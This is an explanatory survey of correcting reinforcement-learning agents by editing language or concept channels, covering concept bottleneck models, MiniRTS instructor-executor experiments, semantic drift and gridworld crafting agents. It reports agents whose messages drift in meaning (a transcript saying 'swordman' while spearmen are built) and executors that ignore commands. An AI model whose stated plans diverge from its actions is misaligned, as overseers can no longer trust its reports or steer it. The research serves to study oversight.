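# Correcting an agent by editing its language or concept channel

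## What it means to edit an agent's language or concept channel

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or the positions of the pieces in a game, and takes an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The agent chooses actions using its policy, π(a | o), which gives the probability of action a given observation o. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time. In most current agents the policy is a neural network, which consists of a great many unlabeled numbers.

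Some designers split an agent's policy into two parts connected by a readable *channel*, which can be a written instruction, a stated thought, or a list of named quantities with their values. The second part acts on what the channel contains, so a person may be able to change the agent's action by editing those contents, without retraining the policy or understanding its weights. How well this works depends on how the two parts learned to work together and on what else connects them.

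### A policy that passes through words

The language design has two parts, an *instructor* and an *executor*. The instructor takes the observation and writes a message m. The executor takes the message and the observation and produces the actions. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, write the two parts as I(m | o) and E(a | m, o). The agent first draws a message and then an action, so the probability of an action is a sum over all the messages that could have led to it:

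π(a | o) = Σₘ I(m | o) · E(a | m, o)

Suppose the instructor writes "attack" with probability 0.7 and "retreat" with probability 0.3, and the executor moves forward with probability 0.9 after "attack" and 0.1 after "retreat". The agent then moves forward with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. If a person fixes the message at "retreat", this probability drops to 0.1.

The executor E receives the observation o as well as the message, because an instruction like "attack with dragon" leaves out where the dragon and the enemy are. Information can therefore reach the action without going through the words. Any such route is a *side path*, and the language design has one built in. Jacob and colleagues also analyse a toy signalling game in which the executor receives only the message, so there is no side path, but that game has only two observations, two messages and two actions.

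The idea of sending decisions through language goes back to *Learning with Latent Language* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2017), which aimed to help programs learn new tasks from little data and explore sensibly, not to correct them. In its one reinforcement learning task, an agent hunts for treasure buried at a fixed offset from some landmark. The agent first learned to follow descriptions of treasure locations, using 250 tasks with human-written descriptions and guidance from an expert policy. On a new task it had no description, so it generated 100 candidate sentences, tried each for about ten episodes, kept the one that earned the most reward and fine-tuned from there. The agent therefore used one sentence for the whole task, whereas in some other systems an instructor writes new messages as the situation changes. Jacob and colleagues call several systems of this second kind latent language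 policies.

### A policy that passes through named concepts

A *concept* here is a named quantity whose value a person can check, such as "enemy in range" or "distance from player to ball". *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) set out the modern design for image classifiers. One network, g, turns the input x into a list of concept values, and another, f, turns those values into the answer, so the whole model is f(g(x)). For knee x-rays, the concepts include bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the answer is a grade of arthritis. Earlier models also made predictions from attributes, but ordinary neural networks had long since overtaken them in accuracy. The paper added a systematic study of what happens when someone edits the concept values.

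To get an agent, replace the image with an observation and the answer with an action. The *encoder* g fills in the concepts, and the *action selector* f picks the action from them:

o → ĉ = g(o) → a = f(ĉ)

The hat on ĉ means that these are estimates. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) uses this form with yes-or-no concepts. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) extends it to a longer chain for Atari video games, which goes from the screen to objects and their properties, then to relations such as distance and speed, and then to the action.

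A list of concepts seldom contains everything that a good decision needs. Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore allow an optional residual layer r, a set of unnamed numbers that the network computes from the observation and hands to the action selector next to the concepts:

a = f(ĉ, r(o))

In the concept design, the action selector receives only named information. This version adds a side path, r, through which it also receives information that has no name.

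A model can also display concepts without having a concept channel. Koh and colleagues describe networks that compute the concepts and the answer separately from the same input. A person can read and overwrite the concepts in such a network, but this won't change the answer, because the network doesn't use the concepts to compute it.

### Four ways to edit

*Substitution* is used in the language design. A person or another source replaces the instructor's message with m*, and the executor draws its action from E(a | m*, o).

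*Override* is the counterpart for concepts. While the agent runs, a person overwrites one or more of the values in ĉ, which gives a corrected list c̄. The action becomes f(c̄), or f(c̄, r(o)) if there is a side path, and the weights stay the same. Koh and colleagues note that such an edit, such as setting "road wet" to "no", changes the value inside the model and not the road itself.

These two edits act while the agent runs. They take effect immediately and last as long as someone keeps supplying values. This is manageable for a classifier, since each x-ray is a separate case. But an agent may make many decisions a second, and each correction a person makes applies to only one frame. This is one reason experiments usually replace the person with an *oracle*, a program with access to the true state.

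*Pruning* removes a concept from the channel so that the action selector cannot use it. Delfosse and colleagues let a user drop a property of objects, such as colour, drop a relation altogether, or forbid a relation for one particular pair of objects. With the last option, a user can remove the distance between the agent and its opponent while keeping all other distances.

A *concept-based reward* leaves the channel alone and changes what training pays for. In the version of Delfosse and colleagues, the user picks a coefficient α for each concept c, and the agent receives, on top of the environment's own reward,

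R_exp = Σⱼ αⱼ · cⱼ

If c is the distance between the paddle and the ball and α is −0.1, the agent loses a tenth of a point at every step for each unit of distance, so it loses less by staying near the ball.

Both of these need training, or retraining if the agent already exists. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) gives two reasons why pruning takes more than blanking out a concept in a finished model. The remaining concepts may partly encode the deleted one, so its influence survives. A model that relied heavily on the deleted concept may also have made little use of better evidence, and so perform badly once that concept is gone. The paper's method, for image classifiers, removes the concept and then retrains the model on reweighted and augmented data.

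A run-time edit gives a person direct control over a single decision but has no lasting effect on the agent. A training-time edit keeps working when nobody is monitoring the agent, but the person controls only the conditions of learning and has to check afterwards what the agent learned.

### Errors before the channel and errors after it

In an invented example, a self-driving delivery van has a channel that holds three concepts: whether a pedestrian is on the crossing ahead, how many metres away the crossing is, and whether the road is wet. The van has no side path. A supervisor watches the road and can overwrite any of the three values.

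Low morning sun dazzles the camera, and the encoder fills in "pedestrian: no" while someone is crossing. The supervisor changes the value to "yes", and the action selector brakes the van, as it has learned to do for pedestrians. The error arose before the channel, and the override corrected it.

The next day the encoder correctly reports a pedestrian 30 metres away and a dry road, but the van speeds up. Its training rewarded punctual deliveries, and the action selector learned to get through crossings before pedestrians do. Every value in the channel is true, so the supervisor finds nothing there to correct. The error arises after the channel, and no override that keeps the values true can fix it.

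A supervisor can also edit the channel dishonestly. If a van always brakes hard for a pedestrian within five metres, the supervisor can stop it by entering "5 metres" even when no pedestrian is that close. This may be right in an emergency, but it requires knowing how the action selector responds rather than the state of the road. It also makes the channel's report false, and the van will speed up again at the next crossing.

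Zabounidis and colleagues say that intervening on their robots corrects only prediction errors in the encoder. Enouen and Galhotra argue that edits at test time fix only surface errors, so a flaw in the model's reasoning returns with the next case. Pruning and concept-based rewards are largely meant to fix such flaws. For example, the van's owner could add a reward term that penalises speed near an occupied crossing, then retrain.

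Editing a language channel can correct somewhat different errors from editing a concept channel. A list of concepts describes the situation, and the agent decides what to do only after that. A message such as "stop at the crossing" is an order, so the instructor has already made part of the decision before the message enters the channel. Substitution can therefore repair a bad plan, while an override that sets concepts to their true values cannot. Substitution does not correct an executor that receives "stop at the crossing" and rolls through it slowly.

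### What an edit needs in order to work

Even when the error lies before the channel, a run-time edit works only if someone knows the right value, the later stage responds to that value as its name suggests, and no path around the channel undoes the change. Much of the clearest evidence on these conditions comes from classifiers, where experimenters can control the data, and it applies to agents only to the extent that the same mechanism operates in them.

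A corrector needs to be accurate on the concepts the encoder gets wrong, so its average accuracy is a poor guide to how much its corrections will help. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) had concept models sort pictures of fictional robots into two types, then let different sources correct the concepts. A simulated expert who was right 80% of the time on every concept recovered 42% of the gain that perfect corrections brought. A language model with about the same average accuracy recovered 11%. Its mistakes were concentrated on whether the robot has knees, which was also the concept the encoder misread most often.

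Andreas and colleagues had seen something similar with words, in tasks outside reinforcement learning. When they gave their picture classifier the true description of the category, which a program had generated, accuracy rose from 70% to 78%. In a string-editing task, the descriptions came from crowd workers, some of whom wrote that they had no idea what the rule was. The model scored 75% with the human descriptions and 80% with the ones it found itself.

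Sometimes the channel cannot represent the correct value. In one experiment by Skirzyński and colleagues, 40% of the test robots had a type of foot that was missing from the training data and so from the list of concepts. With every listed concept corrected, the model classified 77% of those robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. Raman and colleagues call a concept decision-relevant if removing it would make the agent confuse states that require different actions. If the channel lacks such a concept and no side path bypasses the channel, the agent acts the same way in both states, even after the other concepts are corrected.

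The condition on the later stage is that the action must depend on the concept, and must do so in the expected direction. *Prism* (2026) reports a test of the first part on a Go-playing agent. In each of 500 board states, the experimenters replaced the assigned concept with five alternatives, one at a time, and the chosen move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 trials. This is good evidence that the concept affects the move, but the test doesn't show whether the new move was the one a Go player would expect from the new concept, which is what a person editing the concept cares about.

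Dependence on a concept can also disappear unnoticed. Skirzyński and colleagues forced the weight on the knee concept to be non-negative, a restriction a practitioner might reasonably choose, and the weight ended up at zero. Without corrections, the restricted model was more accurate than the original. But correcting every concept improved its accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the original. Someone choosing between the models by their accuracy without corrections would therefore have picked the one that benefited less from correction.

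An edit can change the agent's behavior in an unintended direction if training has given the channel's contents a different meaning from the one a person reads in them. With concepts, the usual cause is leakage, where the values carry extra hidden information. With messages, it is semantic drift, where the agent's use of words moves away from their ordinary meanings.

The remaining obstacle is side paths, which carry information to the output without passing through the named concepts. When someone overrides a concept in the classifier from *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the side path keeps the value it had already computed. If the van had such a path, it might brake when 0.4 · c + 0.6 · r exceeds 0.5, where c is the pedestrian concept and r is an unnamed number that also happens to track pedestrians. If the low sun sets both to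 0 and the supervisor corrects c to 1, the sum is only 0.4 and the van doesn't brake. Koh and colleagues warned in 2020 that nobody can cleanly edit a single concept in a model with a direct route from input to output, because that route may track the same thing.

In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) measure how much a model relies on its side path. They run the model twice, once normally and once with the side path cut off from the input, and count how often the two predictions agree. Models trained for accuracy alone had low agreement, even when adding handwritten digits, where the concepts contain everything needed for the answer. So a network may use a side path simply because it is available. Penalising disagreement during training made the models respond more strongly to corrected concepts. These were image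 classifiers, and the penalty could reduce accuracy where the concepts were incomplete.

*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) remarks that a model which bypasses its channel should react less to both corrupted and corrected concepts. An easier check is therefore to feed the model false values on purpose. If performance barely drops, true values will probably not help much either. Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it, because, as Debot and Marra point out, a model can respond well to corrections and still carry a good deal of task information in its side path. The problem is harder for a language-channel agent, because its executor needs the observation to do its job, so designers cannot close that path.

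## A strategy game played through written instructions

MiniRTS is a small real-time strategy game, in which both sides act continuously instead of taking turns. Each player begins with a town hall and three peasants, mines minerals, puts up buildings that produce soldiers, and tries to destroy the other side. Fog covers the parts of the map that a player's units cannot see. Swordmen do well against spearmen, spearmen against cavalry, and cavalry against swordmen, so choosing the right army matters more than acting quickly.

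Hu, Gong and colleagues built this version of the game for *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions* (2019) to test whether an agent plays better if it first puts its plan into words. They recruited people to play in pairs against scripted opponents. One person, the instructor, typed orders but could not control the units. The other, the executor, controlled the units and was responsible for completing the current order rather than winning the game. Instructors could warn an executor who strayed from the orders, and the researchers ran scripts to check that an order such as "build a barrack" resulted in one being built.

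The pairs played 5,392 games and won 58.6% of them. The instructors wrote 76,045 instructions, about 50,000 of them distinct, ranging from "Attack" to "Send all but 1 peasant to mine". An average game lasted 16 minutes and contained 14 instructions, slightly less than one a minute.

### Two models that imitate the players

Hu and colleagues trained one network for each role. At each step, the instructor network either keeps the current instruction or picks a new one from the 500 that humans gave most often. The executor network reads the map, the state of the units and the last five instructions. For every unit, it chooses a type of action, such as "attack" or "train unit", and then a target. At this stage, both networks learned only by imitating the human record.

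In the main test, the best pair played against a network trained on the same games without instructions. The pair won 57.9% of games, lost 30.5% and drew 11.7%. When the network played a copy of itself, it won 41.2% and lost 40.7%. Facebook AI's *Teaching AI to plan using language in a new open-source strategy game* (2019), a blog post from the same team, compares the 57.9% with the 41.2%, as if two agents had played a common opponent. The pair's ratio of wins to losses, nearly two to one, gives a better idea of its advantage.

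The executor reads the individual words of an instruction, so it can at least attempt an order nobody has given before. An executor that treated each instruction as a single symbol had to label rare sentences "unknown", and it won only 49.6% of its games. The word-reading executor also receives the last five orders, because a unit may still be carrying out an older one such as "keep scouting". When it received only the current order, its win rate fell from 57.9% to 52.9%. But a typed correction is added to the four previous orders without erasing them, so if one of those was the mistake, some units may keep following it.

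The team also watched games and listed what went wrong. The instructor sometimes orders an attack with a unit that the agent does not own, and the executor then plays weakly. A person could help here by typing an order the agent can carry out. The executor also "sometimes acts without instructions", and substituting a different instruction does not correct those actions. Hu and colleagues attribute them partly to the human executors, who did the same, and partly to a failure to learn how actions depend on instructions.

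### People as instructors

Hu and colleagues released a demo and code that let a person type orders to the trained executor. They report no experiment on how well people do this. The 58.6% above comes from people instructing other people. Facebook AI suggests in its blog post that a readable plan might let a user "fine-tune the system's future actions", but reports no test of this.

A later team did measure people, though with new executors. In *Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Wang and Wu (2022) wanted an executor that plays well but still obeys an order to retreat, even when it is about to win. Their training method, RED, alternates between a phase in which the executor plays for reward without receiving commands and one in which it again imitates the human record, along with its own winning games. Reward therefore never directly trains its response to a command, and each return to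 the human record restores the commands' ordinary meanings. For comparison, they trained a reward-only executor, which started from imitation and then played for reward without returning to the human record.

Thirty student volunteers tried four executors and ranked them from 1 (most obedient) to 4. RED averaged 2.3 and the reward-only executor 2.8, with the other two in between. Random ranking would average 2.5, and with 30 students, chance alone could produce this spread. Xu and colleagues also suspect that the students favoured whichever executor they tried first.

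Each volunteer then played two games with each executor, for a total of 60 games per executor. People won clearly more often with RED than with two other executors designed to obey. But they did about as well with the reward-only executor, which Xu and colleagues say is because it ignored commands and played to win. A person's win rate therefore cannot show whether their orders had any effect. The volunteers also had an advantage over a trained instructor, since they could switch off the fog and see the enemy's army.

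Scripted commands give clearer evidence. Xu and colleagues held each executor fixed and changed only the source of its orders, across 1,200 games per setting and three training runs. Their oracle script is given the types of soldiers the enemy trains and orders the ones that beat them. A saboteur script uses the same information to order the worst ones. The human-imitating instructor is the best one the 2019 team released.

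| Source of the commands | Win rate with RED | Win rate with reward-only executor |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 92.6% | 89.3% |
| No commands | 57.8% | 57.5% |
| Random commands | 29.8% | 53.3% |
| Human-imitating instructor | 11.0% | 43.6% |
| Saboteur | 0.9% | 15.9% |

With RED, replacing the trained instructor with the oracle raises the win rate from 11.0% to 92.6%, which is strong evidence that new instructions can redirect an executor. More than half of the gain, 46.8 points, comes from removing the instructor's bad commands, and the oracle's orders add the other 34.8. The oracle gives building orders early on and then lets the executor play alone for much of the game. Because the executor is obedient, bad instructions can also ruin its play, and its win rate with the saboteur is only 0.9%.

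The reward-only executor responds to some commands, although Xu and colleagues class it as ignoring them. Its win rate ranges from 15.9% to 89.3% depending on who gives the orders. It seems to follow a simple building order and disregard much of the rest. When asked at the start of a game to produce a particular kind of soldier, it did so within 30 steps in 82% to 99% of cases, depending on the kind.

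The wording of commands also matters. When Xu and colleagues deleted half the words of each oracle command, RED's win rate dropped from 92.6% to 61.1%, hardly better than with no command. Adding random words did less harm, lowering it to 81.1%. In the supplement to *Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they replaced every word with a marker for "unknown word", and the win rate fell to 24.7%. A person who used only words the executor had never seen would therefore do better to give no command.

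The supplement also describes a volunteer who used a plan that the reward-trained executors were unlikely to find alone. Dragons are expensive, so an agent that saves up for them tends to lose to an early attack, and the trained executors prefer cheaper soldiers. The volunteer noticed that the scripted enemy attacks early in waves, so they ordered guard towers first, then a workshop and four dragons, and then gave the instruction "scout the map". RED placed the towers close together, and the dragons found the enemy and won.

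*Semantically Aligned Task Decomposition in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) replaced the instructor with a pretrained language model rather than a person. Starting from the RED executor, it came close to the results with oracle commands. However, its prompts used the true list of enemy units and the table of which soldier beats which.

### How reward can reverse the meaning of a word

In all of these experiments, the executor learned its words from people and was never trained for reward together with an instructor that could change how it used those words. Such joint training lets the agent surpass the people it learned from, but it also allows semantic drift, because the two networks can adapt to each other. The toy signalling game of Jacob and colleagues, which can be solved by hand, shows when drift happens.

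The instructor sees a triangle or a square, each half the time, and sends one of two messages, "push red" or "push blue". The executor sees only the message and pushes a button. Red is the right button for a triangle and blue for a square. Both players earn a reward if the executor pushes the right button, whatever the message was.

Each player has one adjustable number. The instructor's number p is the probability that it sends "push red" for a triangle, and also that it sends "push blue" for a square. The executor's number q is the probability that it does what the message literally means. The pair then finds the right button with probability

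p · q + (1 − p) · (1 − q)

If p and q are both 1, the two players speak plain English and always succeed. If both are 0, the instructor always sends the wrong words and the executor always does the opposite of what it reads, so the errors cancel and the pair still always succeeds. The two codes therefore earn the same reward. If q starts above ½ and ends below it, the executor has undergone semantic drift.

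Training moves p and q in whatever direction raises the reward. Jacob and colleagues work with half of the probability above, which changes only the speed of learning, and let the steps become very small. The gradients are

dp/dt = q − ½  and  dq/dt = p − ½

So the direction in which each player adjusts depends on what the other currently does. When the instructor uses the wrong words more often than the right ones (p below ½), the executor earns more by not taking them literally. The instructor earns more by choosing the right words when the executor takes them literally more often than not (q above ½). If both conditions hold, the players are making opposite corrections, and the stronger correction determines the outcome.

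Adding the two equations shows that p + q − 1 changes at a rate equal to its own value, so it moves away from zero and never changes sign. Subtracting them shows that the gap between p and q shrinks. Both numbers therefore end up at the same extreme, and their starting sum determines which one. Proposition 1 states that if the starting values sum to less than 1, training brings the executor to q = 0.

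Suppose the executor starts at 0.6, a mild but correct grasp of English, and the instructor starts at 0.3, for a sum of 0.9. Initially, the instructor improves at a rate of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, while the executor gets worse at a rate of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The executor moves twice as fast, and it falls below ½ before the instructor can reach it. From then on, both have a reason to use the words with their meanings reversed.

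| Training time t | Instructor p | Executor q | Pair finds the right button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 46% |
| 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 53% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 77% |
| End | 0 | 0 | 100% |

If a person replaces the instructor and types "push red" whenever red is right, the person's success rate is q. It starts at 60%, better than the agent does alone, and falls to 0% as the agent's own success rate rises to 100%. Someone who watched only the reward would see steady improvement and miss this decline.

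Starting the executor at a higher q protects it. If q starts at 0.9, the words flip only if the instructor starts below 0.1. This is a reason to teach the executor human usage thoroughly before any joint training.

### Why a second task cancels the pull

The remedy that Jacob and colleagues propose is to train the same executor with several instructors, each with a different task. In their second signalling game the colours swap: blue is now right for a triangle and red for a square. This game has its own instructor, whose number p₂ is again the probability of "push red" for a triangle. The first instructor's number becomes p₁. With the executor shared between the games, the equations are

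dp₁/dt = ½(q − ½),  dp₂/dt = −½(q − ½),  dq/dt = ½(p₁ − p₂)

Both instructors start at 0.3 and the executor at 0.6, as before. In the first game, a triangle calls for "push red", which the first instructor sends only 30% of the time. Its usage is mostly wrong, which pulls q down. In the second game, a triangle calls for "push blue", which an instructor with the same habits sends 70% of the time. Its usage is mostly right for its task, which pulls q up by the same amount. These effects cancel, so the executor stays at 0.6 for now.

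The instructors do move. Because the executor leans towards literal meanings, the first one profits from sending "push red" for triangles more often and the second from sending it less often. As p₁ rises above p₂, the difference begins to push q upwards. The solution is

q(t) = ½ + (q₀ − ½) · cosh(t/√2)

until the values reach their limits, where q₀ is the executor's starting value. The function cosh starts at 1 and only grows, so an executor that begins above ½ never falls back. The instructors' starting values have dropped out of the formula altogether. This is Proposition 2: if the two instructors start from the same value and the executor starts above ½, no drift occurs.

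Even with the second task, two instructors who both talk backwards to an executor who acts backwards would win both games every time. The second task only removes the initial push toward this backwards code, so the executor's slight preference for English determines the outcome. This result depends on equal starts. If the first instructor began at 0.1 and the second at 0.9, each would already have its words mostly backwards for its own task, and the same equations would take an executor from 0.6 down to 0.

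Jacob and colleagues stress that the players in this toy game are the simplest possible. Representing each player with a single number assumes that different messages trigger different actions. The toy game also gives the executor no way to choose actions without the message. MiniRTS does, so its executor may learn to rely on the message less, as well as to read it differently.

### Drift in the full game

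For the full game, Jacob and colleagues trained the 2019 networks first on human play, and then trained both together with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or a draw. The instructor could still choose only among the 500 human sentences, so its English stayed grammatical and only the meaning of the sentences could change.

For the multitask version, the team created more variants of the game by changing which soldier beats which. Three variants, including the original, each had its own instructor, and all three shared one executor. The instructors started as identical copies, which matches the condition of Proposition 2. Training runs covered 15,000 games per variant, and the team also tried 45,000. They measured win rates over 2,000 games against scripted opponents.

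With imitation alone, the agent won 30.3% of these games. Reward training raised this to 65.7% on the original game, and multitask training to 76.5%. The team then paired the trained executors with the original human-imitating instructor, which had never adapted to them and still used words as the human players did.

| Setting, original game | Executor trained on one variant | Executor trained on three variants |
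|---|---|---|
| Its own instructor | 65.7% | 76.5% |
| Human-imitating instructor | 48.4% | 60.7% |
| Its own instructor, triple training | 86.9% | 90.6% |
| Human-imitating instructor, triple training | 59.2% | 67.2% |

This swap is the nearest thing in the study to a person taking over. Both reward-trained executors do much better with human-style orders than the original executor did (48.4% and 60.7% against 30.3%), so the words kept much of their effect. But each executor scores 16 to 17 points lower without the partner it trained with. After three times as much training, the losses grow to 23 and 28 points, because the two networks' skill depends more on their being paired the longer they train together.

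Drift explains only part of that loss, because the human-imitating instructor is also a poorer strategist than one trained for reward. It would lose some games even with an executor that interpreted every instruction correctly. To reduce this problem, the team used instructors that had been trained for reward on other variants, without these executors. On one such variant, the single-variant executor won 74.8% of games and the multitask executor won 88.3%. The multitask executor's win rate fell to 33.2% with random instructions, so the instructions clearly mattered.

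Multitask training helps, but much of the multitask executor's advantage comes from playing more games. It played 15,000 games in each of three variants, or 45,000 in total. After triple training to match that total, the single-variant executor scored 59.2% with the human-imitating instructor, compared with 60.7% for the multitask executor. That 1.5-point difference is about as large as the sampling error in 2,000 games. With the other unfamiliar instructors, the multitask executor led by 14 to 15 points when both executors had played the same number of games per variant, but by only 2 to 4 points when they had played the same number in total.

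Jacob and colleagues also ran a more direct test that did not depend on winning. They gave each executor randomly chosen messages, kept the cases where the message ordered a named unit and the executor trained some unit, and tabulated how often each named unit led to each trained unit. If an executor used every word in its ordinary sense, all its probability would be on the table's diagonal, where name and unit agree. The off-diagonal entries summed to 2.98 for the single-variant executor and 1.98 for the multitask one. If the table has one row for each of the seven units a player can train, the executors trained the wrong unit in about 43% and 28% of cases, respectively, averaged over the names.

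These error rates are large, but they overstate the effect of reward training. The comparison leaves out the executor before reward training, which already tended to act without instructions. Random messages can also order a soldier that the agent doesn't yet have the building to train, and if the executor then trains a peasant, the table counts an error. Comparing the two executors is fairer than using either sum, since both were given the same kind of test.

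### From swordman to spearman

Some words shifted in meaning more than others, and "swordman" shifted towards "spearman". Jacob and colleagues hypothesize that this happened because spearmen are slightly stronger overall in the original game. After imitation learning, the executor would occasionally train a spearman when ordered to train a swordman, and it would win those games slightly more often. Reward training makes whatever the executor did in winning games more likely, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the soldier matches the order, so the mistake would become more common.

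The instructor also receives only the result of the game, so it has little incentive to keep the meaning of its orders fixed. If an order for swordmen yields good spearmen, the word "swordmen" can shift in meaning without worsening the result for either network.

The attack table alone does not explain why spearmen should be stronger. Swordmen and spearmen have the same multipliers (1.5 against one kind of enemy, 1.0 against two and 0.5 against another), but against different enemies. The advantage must come from elsewhere in the game or from how the opponents play. One of the extra training variants swaps these two rows, so swordmen attack with the spearmen's multipliers and vice versa. This is the closest the full game comes to the swapped colours of the signalling game, and it may be part of why multitask training slowed the drift.

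A person can give the right order and still fail to correct the agent, because the executor may train a different unit. Suppose the enemy is training spearmen. The standard counter is swordmen, which attack spearmen at 1.5 times normal strength. The person types "build another swordman", but the executor trains a spearman, and the two armies meet on equal terms. Substituting spearmen may have helped on average over many games, which is how the executor learned to do it, but it fails in the exceptional situations where a person would intervene.

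Reading the agent's messages doesn't reveal the problem either. Facebook AI proposed in its blog post on the imitation-trained agent that understanding an action could be as simple as reading the agent's internal transcript. But after joint training, the transcript may say "swordman" when the agent builds spearmen. A user would have to compare the orders with the units that appear, one word at a time. The user could then type whatever word produces swordmen, much as the supervisor of the delivery van could stop it by entering a false distance.

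The 500-sentence limit adds further uncertainty, because the executor received only those sentences during reward training and a person can type others. The executor interprets a sentence from its words, so a shift learned on "build swordman" may carry over to longer orders that contain "swordman". Jacob and colleagues did not test free-form orders or human instructors. Xu and colleagues tested both, but only on executors that had not been trained jointly with an instructor. So neither study tested people directing a jointly trained executor, where drift would harm them most directly.

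### Drift in more recent systems

In an older result, Lee, Cho and Kiela found that agents which start out with human language drift away from it once a non-linguistic reward drives their training, unless further constraints prevent this. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) applies the result to language-model agents that train together, and predicts the same pressure wherever developers reward a group of agents for cooperating.

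*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) studies single language models, with no separate executor, that train on tasks with automatically checkable answers. It proves that such training, unlike imitation, puts no upper limit on drift, and that capping the drift also caps the expected reward. In its experiments, copies of one model that trained on the same task from different random seeds became less legible to one another. Similarly, an executor in MiniRTS did worse with an instructor it had not trained with.

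The theorem seems less encouraging than the results of Jacob and colleagues, whose multitask agents drifted less and usually won more, but both can be right. In the signalling game, English and its reverse earn the same reward, so keeping English loses nothing. Where a private usage earns more, as with "swordman" in the original game, a designer who insists on ordinary meanings gives up some reward. MiniRTS may show such a loss. With triple training on one of its variants, the multitask agent won 83.5% of games and the single-variant agent 91.4%, although that comparison does not separate the effect of clear language from the effect of sharing an executor.

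Current robots often use the same division of labour as MiniRTS. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) adopts a hierarchical scheme in which a high-level policy turns a task into a subtask or another steering command, and a low-level policy acts on the command and the camera images. The low-level policy learns from expert demonstrations, so the pressure that shifted the meaning of "swordman" is absent unless joint reward training follows. *See Less, Specify More* (2026) reports that its robot executor typically tries to carry out a wrong subtask and does not recover by itself. This is a weakness when the planner errs, but it suggests that the executor would also follow a subtask corrected by a person.

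For systems that do drift, *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes regular vocabulary tests. Two agents judge the same events, and the procedure certifies a term only if they disagree about it rarely enough. The agents then reason only with certified terms and repeat the test later to catch words whose use has changed. This cut disagreement by 72% to 96% in simulations and by 51% between fine-tuned language models. A person who instructs a jointly trained executor could use a similar list, with the human players' usage as the standard. The list might include "spearman" but would leave out "swordman" until the executor again responded to that word by training swordmen.

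## Gridworld agents that write their plans in words

A gridworld is a game on a board of squares, where an agent moves one square at a time and picks up or uses what it finds. It is much simpler than MiniRTS, and a program can often work out a good next step, so experimenters can easily get correct instructions. Two teams built gridworld agents that write their plans as they act. Both agents benefit from learning with language, but there is less evidence that a person can redirect them than for the MiniRTS executor.

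### A crafting game with written steps

*Ask Your Humans* (Chen, Gupta and Marino, 2020) used a crafting game on a five-by-five board. To make an item, the agent usually fetches a tool, mines a resource with it and takes the result to a crafting bench. Doors may block the way until it finds a key or a switch. The recipe for iron ore has one step, and the one for a diamond pickaxe has five. Each step takes several moves, and the agent has 100 moves in all.

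Crowd workers played 5,601 games covering 14 crafts. They typed an instruction, such as "Grab the pickaxe", carried it out themselves and then typed the next one. From these games, a language generator (the instructor) learned to write instructions word by word, and a policy (the executor) learned to choose among eight actions.

After correcting a bug in their figures, Chen and colleagues reported that imitation alone gave a success rate of roughly 40% on one-step crafts and 0% on five-step ones. They therefore trained the policy further with a reward for each finished craft. They froze the language generator during this stage because letting the reward change it had distorted its English, an early form of semantic drift.

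Freezing the generator keeps training from changing its sentences, but the policy can still change how it responds to them. As in the signalling game, a frozen generator that mostly uses words correctly should lead the policy to act on their literal meanings. But if the generator regularly writes the wrong word in some situation, the reward teaches the policy to ignore that word and do what the craft requires.

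The main test used 35 crafts that the agent had never practised, with 100 games for each.

| Recipe steps | Number of crafts | Reward only | Demonstrations and reward, no language | With language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 46% | 81% | 98% |
| 3 | 12 | 0% | 39% | 49% |
| 5 | 5 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| All | 35 | 23% | 55% | 69% |

Language also made it easier to teach the agent something new. In one experiment, the team withheld some crafts from reward training and taught them only through annotated games. With about 40 of these games, the agent finished 47% of the three-step crafts, compared with 23% for an agent trained on the same games without the words. Results varied widely between runs, but a person could plausibly make a lasting correction this way, by writing down the steps of the task, demonstrating them and retraining the agent.

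Chen and colleagues did not test substitution in any experiment. The success rates therefore show that instructions are useful for training, but not whether a person could correct a game in progress.

Substituting a different sentence would also be awkward in this design, because the policy receives the generator's memory state after the last word, a set of 32 numbers, rather than the words themselves. These numbers depend on the sentence, but they may also carry information about the board that the sentence leaves out, because the generator starts each sentence from its encoding of the board. This is the language counterpart of leakage in concepts. A corrector would have to run their own sentence through the generator and pass the resulting numbers to the policy, and those numbers could still contain the extra information.

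The policy also receives information outside the instruction, namely the board, the agent's inventory and the goal. It needs these inputs, since a version that received only the instruction failed even at one-step crafts. Some sample games suggest how much they matter, because the agent crafted something other than what its instruction named. When the gowas a leather door, the agent's last instruction was to go to "the leather boots bench" and craft, but it made a leather door. In another game, the instruction was to craft at the diamond boots, and the agent made diamond leggings.

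Chen and colleagues do not report which benches were on the board in these games. If there was only one, any mention of a bench would have led the agent to it. The policy also received the goal directly, so it could make a door even though the instruction mentioned boots. This let the agent recover from its own mistake, but if a person had typed "boots" because they wanted boots, the direct goal input might have led the agent to make a door anyway.

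Chen and colleagues found two kinds of failure. Sometimes the generator wrote the wrong material, such as "iron ingot" when the goal was a gold ingot. Other times the instruction was sensible but the policy failed to carry it out. A person typing better instructions could help only with the first kind, and they do not say how common each kind was.

### Imitating a planner's thoughts

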